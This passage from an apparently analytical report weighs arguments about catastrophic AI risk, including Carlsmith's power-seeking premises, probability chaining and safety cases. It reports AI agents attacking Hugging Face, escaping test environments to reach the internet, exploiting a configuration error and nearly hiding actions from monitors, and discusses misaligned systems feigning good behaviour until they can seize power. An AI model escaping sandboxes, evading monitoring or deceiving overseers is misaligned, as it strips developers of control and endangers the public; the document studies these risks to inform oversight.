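Developers can also limit what a system can access and do, without knowing its goals. Stix and colleagues recommend this because researchers understand so little about how models' abilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control. The precaution is sensible but may not last. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to have growing reasons to give AI systems more access, and they think a very advanced system might persuade people to grant it more.

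Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence to determine whether or how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to loss of control. They also find it unclear whether current research on misalignment will be enough. Some experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, while others think that even human extinction is plausible. Field's survey found a similar split over whether people could simply turn off a misbehaving system.

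### Whether anyone will find a method in time

Whether control will come in time depends on when companies build much stronger systems and when researchers learn to control them, and nobody knows either date. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that investment in capabilities continues to outpace work on safety. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much more safety research is needed. Someone who thinks permanent control is impossible, as Roman Yampolskiy does, can ignore the dates, but no proof of impossibility has won wide acceptance.

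AI may also speed up the search for a method. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten target failures. If AI can take over a large part of safety research, methods could arrive much sooner than they would through human effort alone. But mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and someone had to identify these ten before the systems could work on them. The most dangerous failures of a much stronger system might be ones that nobody has noticed. Automation can also speed up capabilities research, so both dates might come sooner but in the same order.

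People would still have to check the automated researchers' work. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to verify that oversight. OpenAI's finding makes this more worrying, because people who can't follow an automated researcher's reasoning have one less way to tell good safety research from research that only looks good. How hopeful Anthropic's study should make us therefore depends partly on whether people can keep monitoring the models that do such work.

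Stix and colleagues argue that society will almost certainly face a threat of losing control of AI eventually. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, access and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

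This argument is strongest if the yearly danger stays about the same. An illustrative 1% chance each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, but if people halved the yearly chance every ten years, the total would be only about 18%. Facing a threat is also different from losing control, and Stix and colleagues think that good preparation could contain the danger indefinitely. Their argument is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that nobody will find a method in time.

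### Why opposite statements can both deserve low confidence

As with the other claims, these ratings are only illustrations. The table includes the opposite of the statement that present methods will fail:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody today has a reliable method for keeping much stronger systems under control | Medium | High | High |
| Present methods will fail on much stronger systems | Medium | Low | Low |
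| Present methods will keep much stronger systems under control | Medium | Low | Low |
| Nobody will find a method that works in time | Limited | Low | No rating |

The two low ratings are consistent, even though present methods will either fail or work, because confidence ratings, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 100%. If a new drug has cured some mice and harmed others, and nobody has given it to a person, a doctor could reasonably have low confidence both that it will help people and that it won't.

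The evidence that methods for controlling AI will fail in future systems comes mostly from the misbehaviour of present models, while those who expect the methods to work rely mostly on safeguards that have helped with present models. Both sides have to assume that these results will hold for much stronger systems, an assumption nobody has been able to test.

The broader statements "people can control future systems" and "people cannot control future systems" are probably both false if each is meant to apply to every system, because people may be able to control some designs and not others.

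A stricter panel would call the evidence in the two middle rows limited, because none of it comes from much stronger systems. Because agreement is also low, it would leave both statements unrated. This may be closer to the view of Bengio and colleagues, who find the evidence on scaling insufficient. A panel that does give the low ratings should print them together. They rest on the same evidence, but "low confidence that present methods will control advanced AI" sounds like a warning, while "low confidence that present methods will fail" sounds reassuring.

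Developers could improve this evidence by predicting, before they train a stronger model, how well a method will work on it. If the predictions came true for several generations of models, a panel could extrapolate from a tested trend. The trend could still mislead the panel, because a misaligned system might behave well only while people could correct it.

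## What else must be true for the four claims to add up to catastrophe

A panel with excellent evidence for all four claims still couldn't conclude that AI will cause a catastrophe. The claims don't form a single chain of reasoning, and each route to catastrophe also requires steps that none of them covers.

Of the four claims, only fast growth in capabilities contributes to both routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. Showing that chatbots give no useful help with weapons would therefore not refute the loss-of-control argument, and solving alignment would not prevent misuse.

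### The misuse route

For someone to cause a catastrophe with a weapon made with AI's help, all of these things would have to happen:

1. A person or group wants to cause mass harm.
2. A model gives them knowledge they couldn't have found elsewhere, despite its safeguards.
3. They obtain the materials, the equipment and somewhere to work.
4. They make a working weapon and release it effectively.
5. Defences fail, so that the police don't stop the attack and health authorities don't contain it.
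6. The harm grows until at least a tenth of humanity is dead.

The four claims cover only the second step. (A group could also use AI to seize lasting power over everyone else, which would take money, soldiers or computers instead of laboratory materials.) The evidence for the other steps comes mostly from outside AI research. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill people with biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, though it did kill people with the nerve agent sarin. Its attempts show that the intent exists and that a group with intent and money can still fail at the fourth step.

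*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated how much the second step changes the risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that models had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. But a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, over 8,000 times the survey's threshold, so the survey is little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe.

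Forecasters expected a weaker link when they considered the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would become only twice as likely. One reason may be that a novice who succeeds in the laboratory still has to complete the remaining steps. Another may be that better help for novices wouldn't affect outbreaks that start with experts or accidents.

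### The loss-of-control route in six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out one version of the loss-of-control route in detail. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
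- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith calls these "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument is that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
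2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek or keep power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet if deployed, than to build ones that would do so, because of problems with their objectives, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways because of problems with their objectives. Together they might cause over $1 trillion of damage.
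5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first is conditional on the earlier ones being true. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The third premise is weaker than it may look, because a system only has to behave well in situations it will actually meet. Developers could achieve this by limiting what it can do or where people use it, even if its objectives remain flawed. The four component claims match the premises only in part:

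| Premise | What the four claims contribute | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Fast growth in capabilities | Whether growth will continue far enough |
| 2. Strong incentives | Nothing | The whole premise |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | Misalignment in current models, and doubts about control | Whether unsafe systems will look attractive |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | Doubts about control | Whether people will deploy such systems and ignore warnings |
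| 5. Humanity is permanently disempowered | Doubts about control | Scale, failed correction and permanence |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | Nothing | Why losing power would be so bad |

None of the premises depends on the claim about hazardous knowledge. The sixth premise is true by definition if "catastrophe" includes people permanently losing the power to decide their own future. Carlsmith defines the word by how good humanity's future could be, so he has to consider whether AI systems might create a good future without people in charge, which he thinks is unlikely.

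The six premises don't cover every way of losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society enough. A misaligned system could also kill a tenth of humanity before people shut it down. That would be a catastrophe even though the fifth premise would be false.

### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Few people would knowingly release a system that was already attacking its owners, so a dangerous system would probably have to look useful and safe to be released. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food for designing vaccines. In a pandemic, people would face great pressure to use the chimpanzees more widely, even if they suspected that the animals would seize power to get more food. Anyone who refused might fall behind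 a rival who used them.

Competition doesn't always lower safety standards. As Carlsmith points out, drug companies also race to be first, but regulation, market forces and legal liability may keep their standards high. In 2021, he also had some doubt that planning systems would be useful enough for companies to want them. That doubt is harder to maintain now that OpenAI uses agents for its own research.

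There is strong evidence that companies want to build capable agents, but much less that they would release one they had good reason to think would seek power. Catastrophe by this route requires them either to accept that danger or to misjudge it, and misjudging it may be easier. A system that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere, and companies will find it harder to leave a system unused the more useful it proves in tests.

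### From great damage to permanent catastrophe

The trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and people remained in charge. So AI systems could do enough damage to make the fourth premise true without coming close to disempowering humanity.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues examined whether AI could cause the most extreme outcome, human extinction, through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of germs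 could come closer to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable by having someone produce a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, if it could evade international monitoring.

Vermeer's team thinks AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going without people. They consider this very hard but not impossible. However, extinction would be much harder to cause than the death of a tenth of humanity, which might easily result from a full nuclear war.

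Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that a system in control would probably stay in control, so it could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. This is a good answer to the objection that extinction would take too long, but it assumes that people could never regain control.

Permanence is hard to establish because nobody can observe it. A system with lasting goals might keep trying to hold power, and might make more copies of itself than people could find. But it would need computers, electricity and probably factories, and people might have other AI systems on their side. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even when people gradually hand over their decisions to AI, the loss of control is permanent only if they can no longer realistically replace or overrule the system.

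### Whether warnings would lead people to correct the problem

If AI improves gradually, people may see smaller failures before a catastrophic one and fix the cause. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that people presumably wouldn't keep building systems that failed in horrible and confusing ways. People have shown such restraint before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

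Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be overoptimistic. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a superficial fix may hide it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems may also show fewer warning signs, because they can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch.

Competition can weaken the response even when everyone sees the danger. If making a system safe takes extra time or money, or reduces its performance (an "alignment tax"), a cautious company may fall behind a less cautious one. Climate change is a discouraging comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus by the 1980s, but the problem kept growing.

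In 2026, AI companies responded to several real warnings. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release. It used the time to improve monitoring and secure its research environments, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this caution with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

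OpenAI's first correction wasn't enough. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

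Since resuming training after the pause, OpenAI has trained its leading models with stored copies of web pages and no live connection, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This limits what a misaligned model can reach without changing its goals. Outside checks are also incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

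These events are fairly good evidence that leading companies will accept short delays and moderate extra expense after an alarming failure. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profil's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The company accepted this alignment tax. But a two-week pause is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for two years while its rivals continued.

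Governments and companies could reduce the pressure by agreeing on common rules. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it may be least effective when companies are most tempted to break it. But it suggests that rivals can agree on some precautions, and it could lead to binding rules.

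### Whether the missing steps have the least evidence

The steps that the four claims leave out may be the weakest part of the argument, because they come late and involve events far larger than any AI incident so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) supports this view. It finds strong evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud but limited real-world exposure to catastrophic risks, for which the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. Detailed accounts of the later steps are also scarce. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who discuss a sudden loss of control concentrate on preventing or aligning superintelligence and tend to spend less effort on concrete scenarios.

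However, some of the missing steps have better evidence than parts of the four claims. Companies' incentives to build agents are easy to see, and history shows that some groups want to cause mass harm. One of the four claims, that people won't be able to control future systems, is about as speculative as the missing steps.

The evidence about misaligned models also has serious gaps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. It rates each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the experiment. No study scored highly on the last point. The review calls loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength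 of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It covers models only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 incidents.

All eight properties concern the models themselves, not how far the harm would spread or whether people could recover from it. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. The later steps are even harder to test, since nobody can stage a worldwide loss of control to see whether it is permanent, so having little evidence about those steps doesn't mean they are unlikely.

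The suspicion is right about scale and permanence, but wrong about intent and the incentive to build agents. It is partly right about correction, which has now happened in real cases, but only after failures that people could contain.

### How the steps depend on one another

A panel could rate every step and still misjudge how likely the steps are to occur together, because several have the same causes. The most important shared cause is greater capability, which can help a malicious person do more harm, extend the reach of a misaligned system, and make the system's work harder for people to check. If a forecaster learned that AI in 2035 would be far better than people at science and hacking, they would have reason to raise their estimates for all three.

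AI capability can strengthen defences as well as attacks. In a small example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, during tests of the company's defences. A criminal could have used such a flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, and a misaligned agent might have used it to spread. Because OpenAI found and disclosed the flaw, Brotli's developers could release a corrected version. The effect of capability on the overall risk therefore depends partly on who finds the flaws first.

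National security analysts often describe risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may affect all three factors at once by helping attackers, adding complexity to systems that people already struggle to understand, and leaving less time to respond. Competition is another shared cause, because it can push companies to deploy agents sooner, test them less, and resist expensive corrections.

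Some steps make later ones less likely. A frightening but limited failure could lead to stricter rules, so a world with many visible accidents might be safer than one with few. Carlsmith warns that people may treat his premises as less connected than they are, because it is hard to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises turned out to be true. Someone who thinks the fourth premise unlikely today might rethink the fifth after seeing AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings.

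The two routes can also affect each other. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might behave well for years because it expects people to catch it if it misbehaves, and then seek power once other AI systems have disrupted society. A large epidemic that someone started with AI's help could provide the same opportunity.

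## Combining the claims as probabilities

Some forecasters are willing to put a probability on each step of a route to catastrophe. The chain rule turns these into the probability that every step happens. It multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second on the assumption that the first is true, then by the probability of the third on the assumption that the first two are true, and so on:

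P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one claim assuming others are true. The rule works however closely the claims are connected, because the conditional probabilities already account for the connections.

### Carlsmith's six figures

Carlsmith used this rule for his argument about AI systems that seek power. In 2021, he gave the six premises these probabilities:

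| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies can build the systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
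| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure came from his own forecast of AI progress. He left a 20% chance that the second premise was false because collections of specialised systems might do the work that seems to call for a planning agent. He gave the third a probability below 50% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system deceived its developers. On the fifth, he thought that a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage would already be in serious trouble but might still correct the problem.

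Small changes to the figures change the result a lot. If we add ten percentage points to each of the first five, the product rises to 12%, and if we subtract ten points from each, it falls below 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. He advises readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

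He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but gave no new figures for the premises. Faster progress in AI can't account for the whole increase, because even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about disasters that don't fit the six premises.

### Multiplying the wrong figures

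A common mistake is to estimate each step separately and then multiply the estimates as though the steps were independent. Suppose a route has four steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if AI becomes far more capable than people and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks these two futures equally likely would give each step, taken alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying the four estimates gives about 6%.

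The right probability for all four steps is about 33%. In the first future, they all happen 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and in the second they almost never do, so the average is about half of 66%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires, gives the same answer. The first step has a 50% chance. Once it has happened, the first future is much more likely, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the earlier steps have happened, the third has an 89% chance and the fourth 90%.

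Multiplying the separate probabilities can also give a result that is too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious but limited AI disaster, and a 50% chance overall that companies leave the underlying fault uncorrected. If such a disaster would frighten most companies into correcting the fault, the chance that they leave it uncorrected after a disaster might be only 20%. The probability of a disaster followed by no correction is then 10%, while multiplying the two separate figures gives 25%.

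### When nobody knows how the claims are connected

A panel may have a probability for each claim taken alone but no idea how the claims affect one another. It then can't calculate the probability that all of them are true, but it can work out the limits. For n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- The probability that all are true is at most the smallest of the n probabilities.
- It is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that sum is negative.

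The upper limit holds because the claims can't all be true unless the least likely one is. For the lower limit, suppose four claims each have a 10% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two are false together, so the chance that one of them is false is 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that all four are true.

| Probability of each of four claims | Lowest possible result | Result if the claims are independent | Highest possible result |
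|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.7 |

If four claims are each 90% likely, the conclusion is at least 60% likely, however the claims are connected. If each is 70% likely, a panel that knows nothing about the connections can't tell whether the conclusion is possible. The four 30% chances of failure add up to 120%, so in the worst case at least one claim is always false. In the best case, the claims are all true together or all false together, and the conclusion is 70% likely.

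These limits apply only to a single chain in which every claim is necessary. The four component claims don't form such a chain, so a panel can't use the limits on them. The limits also use the probability of each claim taken alone, so Carlsmith's conditional probabilities shouldn't be used to calculate them.

### Joining the routes

A catastrophe needs only one route to succeed. The probability of at least one of two routes, A and B, is

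P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding the probabilities of the two routes to catastrophe counts their overlap twice, so the overlap must be subtracted once. Carlsmith's first estimate for loss of control was 5%. With an illustrative 3% for misuse, the overlap is 0.15% and the total is 7.85% if the routes are independent. If they can never both happen, the total is 8%. If misuse leads to catastrophe only in worlds where loss of control does too, the total is 5%.

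So the connection between the routes changes the total by at most three percentage points, whereas the connections between steps can decide whether a route is likely or impossible. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the steps. But this is true only when the routes are few and unlikely. Ten routes at 3% each come to 30% if no two can happen together, 26% if they are independent, and only 3% if they all depend on the same rare condition. Adding up a long list of scenarios may therefore count much of the same danger several times.

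The total also leaves out any route that nobody has listed. For this reason, Carlsmith treats his own product as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI systems. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system that was never attractive to deploy. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

### The same arithmetic in an argument for safety

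Developers face the same problem when they argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader could be in one small part of such an argument, and expressed that confidence as a probability rather than a verbal grade.

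They examined one claim in their safety case for cyberattacks, that if an AI system made a new type of attack possible, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this one: monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day, the developer updates the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. A reader needs to know how likely each of the three is on the evidence and whether that evidence is suitable. The reader also has to accept that the three claims together are enough. The argument needs all seven of these components.

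Barrett and colleagues combined the seven probabilities in two ways, both from Assurance 2.0, an existing framework for safety arguments. The product method multiplies the probabilities, assuming they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each component (1 minus its probability) and subtracts the total from 1. With invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product method gave about 0.17. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the second method gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to 0.

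They then asked how sure a reader would have to be of each component to be 95% sure of the whole. If every component has the same probability p, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum-of-doubts method requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%, because five percentage points of doubt divided among seven components leaves about 0.7 points each. The methods differ only in how they treat cases where components fail together, and such cases are rare when every doubt is small.

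Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to be 99.3% sure of any of these components. A complete safety case would have many more components, and 95% confidence may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

They also give several reasons not to take the result too literally. The components may not be independent, since one team with one budget might do the monitoring, the updating and the shutting down. (They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it, because it gives the same lower limit as the one for n claims above, which holds however the claims are connected.) Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because a developer who splits a vague step into three well-supported ones adds three doubts. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result by hand to make up for this, which Barrett and colleagues consider ad hoc and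 subjective.

An argument can also support a claim with two independent lines of evidence. If each is 92% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.4%. Barrett and colleagues expect that safety cases built this way might do better, though the lines of evidence would have to be truly independent.

A result of 0.17 doesn't mean that the system is probably dangerous, because a safe system can have a poor safety case. But the example shows that a long chain of steps makes a conclusion look less likely and therefore harder to defend, whether the conclusion is safety, as in this seven-step case, or catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's six-step argument.

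### Whether long chains push estimates too low

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, which implied at most about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

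Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The mistake was to think that Trump, after winning four stages, would still have only an even chance at each of the remaining two. Even forecasters who know they need conditional probabilities may not adjust them enough. The right figures can also look overconfident, since matching the market's estimate would have required something like 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other.

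Arbital lists other causes. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages produces a lower final probability. Someone who already doubts the conclusion will be tempted to add stages, and some stages turn out to be unnecessary. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid it.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps a probability near 50%, the result tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it came more from the form of the argument than from the evidence.

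Soares also tested himself. He gave the three premises of a shorter version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises came to 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake. But the drop is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, most of which comes from disagreement about AI itself. For example, Soares expected much faster progress and doubted that people would learn from warnings.

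Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He points out that a short argument can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold. In his reply to Soares, he gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Judging this as a single event and calling it fairly unlikely would be a mistake. He says an argument should be divided into as many steps as it really has. For AI catastrophe, he thinks that means at least two and probably three: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and lose everything.

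He also tried a three-premise version himself, giving the premises 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original result. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he had grown used to the longer version and was trying to keep his figures consistent. He did concede to Soares that worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may often be the same worlds in which it takes over, and he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise for that reason.

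Carlsmith had also rewritten the argument in terms of survival, so that readers who like to sound sceptical would not automatically favour low risk. Soares answered that this left the bias in place, because humanity still survived if any one of the steps to disaster failed. He thought a fairer check would be to write survival as a series of conditions that must all hold. For example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of getting these are 50%, 75% and 60%, they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

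Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe and this 22.5% chance of survival can't both be right, because the two must add up to 100%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without one of the three conditions. For example, a fairly weak research community might solve an easy problem. Arbital finds the same fault in many long chains, where a step that seems necessary turns out not to be. The exercise is still useful, because a panel could ask each forecaster for both chains and have them explain any mismatch, which would show which steps they had wrongly treated as necessary.

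Others think the objection goes too far. Yudkowsky had also criticised a blogger's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger, jefftk (2016), replies that his figures were conditional all along and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He adds that businesses often estimate sales in stages, such as how many people will see an advertisement, visit the site and buy something, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can compare its estimates with last month's sales, and nobody can check the steps to catastrophe that way.

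### A test of the objection

Figures in Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* allow a rough test of how much the stages matter. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey covered steps much like Carlsmith's, but on the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Bates also asked directly for the chance that such an AI, out of human control, would cause a catastrophe.

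| | Average direct estimate | Product of the average estimates for each step |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| Self-described experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Estimating the risk in stages lowered the result by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. This fits the objection, but the effect is far too small to explain why some people put the risk at 5% and others at 77%.

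Part of the difference may also come from the averaging. Suppose one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If we instead average their answers at each step first, we get 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, even though neither person has made a mistake. If the people Bates surveyed tended to be worried about every step or about none, averaging first would have lowered the products in the table. The direct estimates may not have been better either, since a direct guess can overlook steps, just as a list can include unnecessary ones.

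### Replacing each figure with a range

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, but people disagree widely about these probabilities. Bates therefore ran the survey to get a spread of possible values for each premise, and used these to calculate a spread of possible risks. The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to study why nobody has found alien civilisations.

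Bates concludes that the risk is probably below 3% and gives 1.6% as the best single estimate, which is far below both figures from the survey.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose there are three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
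| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is high only if every figure is high. In the other seven of the eight combinations, at least one figure is low and the risk is about 8% or less. A forecaster who used the average of 50% for each step would get 12.5%, and might not realise that this describes none of the eight cases well.

However, the average of the eight risks is also exactly 12.5%. If the uncertainties about different steps are independent, as they are here, replacing single figures with ranges changes how the results are spread but not their average. If the uncertainties rise and fall together, the average goes up. So the ranges alone can't explain why Bates's headline figure is so low.

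Bates's estimate is low mainly because he used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very small risks than an ordinary average does. Critics of the essay objected to this choice, and one pointed out that the ordinary average of the same results is just under 10%. The difference matters to anyone placing a bet. Suppose we think a machine is equally likely to have a 50% or a 1% chance of failing. Over many such machines, about 25.5% would fail, so an insurer should use that figure. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%.

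There are reasonable arguments for using the geometric mean when several people estimate the same probability, and Bates's ranges come from different people's opinions. Bates regards both averages as poor substitutes for the whole spread. That seems right for presenting the results, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on prevention. The ordinary average is usually the better guide for that decision, because a rare world with a 73% risk contributes far more to the expected harm than several worlds with a risk below 1%.

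The model also has the same limits as the argument it copies. Bates says the result holds only if catastrophe requires every step in the series. The survey had faults too, including a question about "alignment" that respondents understood in different ways.

The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. In the three-step example, the risk starts at 12.5%. If researchers found that the first step's true probability was 90%, the estimate would rise to 22.5%, and if it was 10%, the estimate would fall to 2.5%. Bates recommends that funders put more effort into finding out which kind of world we live in. Bates thinks the most useful early question is how likely AI alignment is to turn out to be easy. Few people have tried to estimate that probability.

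## Combining the claims as confidence ratings

All of these calculations need a probability for each step. For many steps, a panel that follows the IPCC's rules will have only a grade, such as "medium confidence", and for some it won't have even that. It therefore needs another way to get from the steps to the conclusion.

### Why panels can't multiply grades

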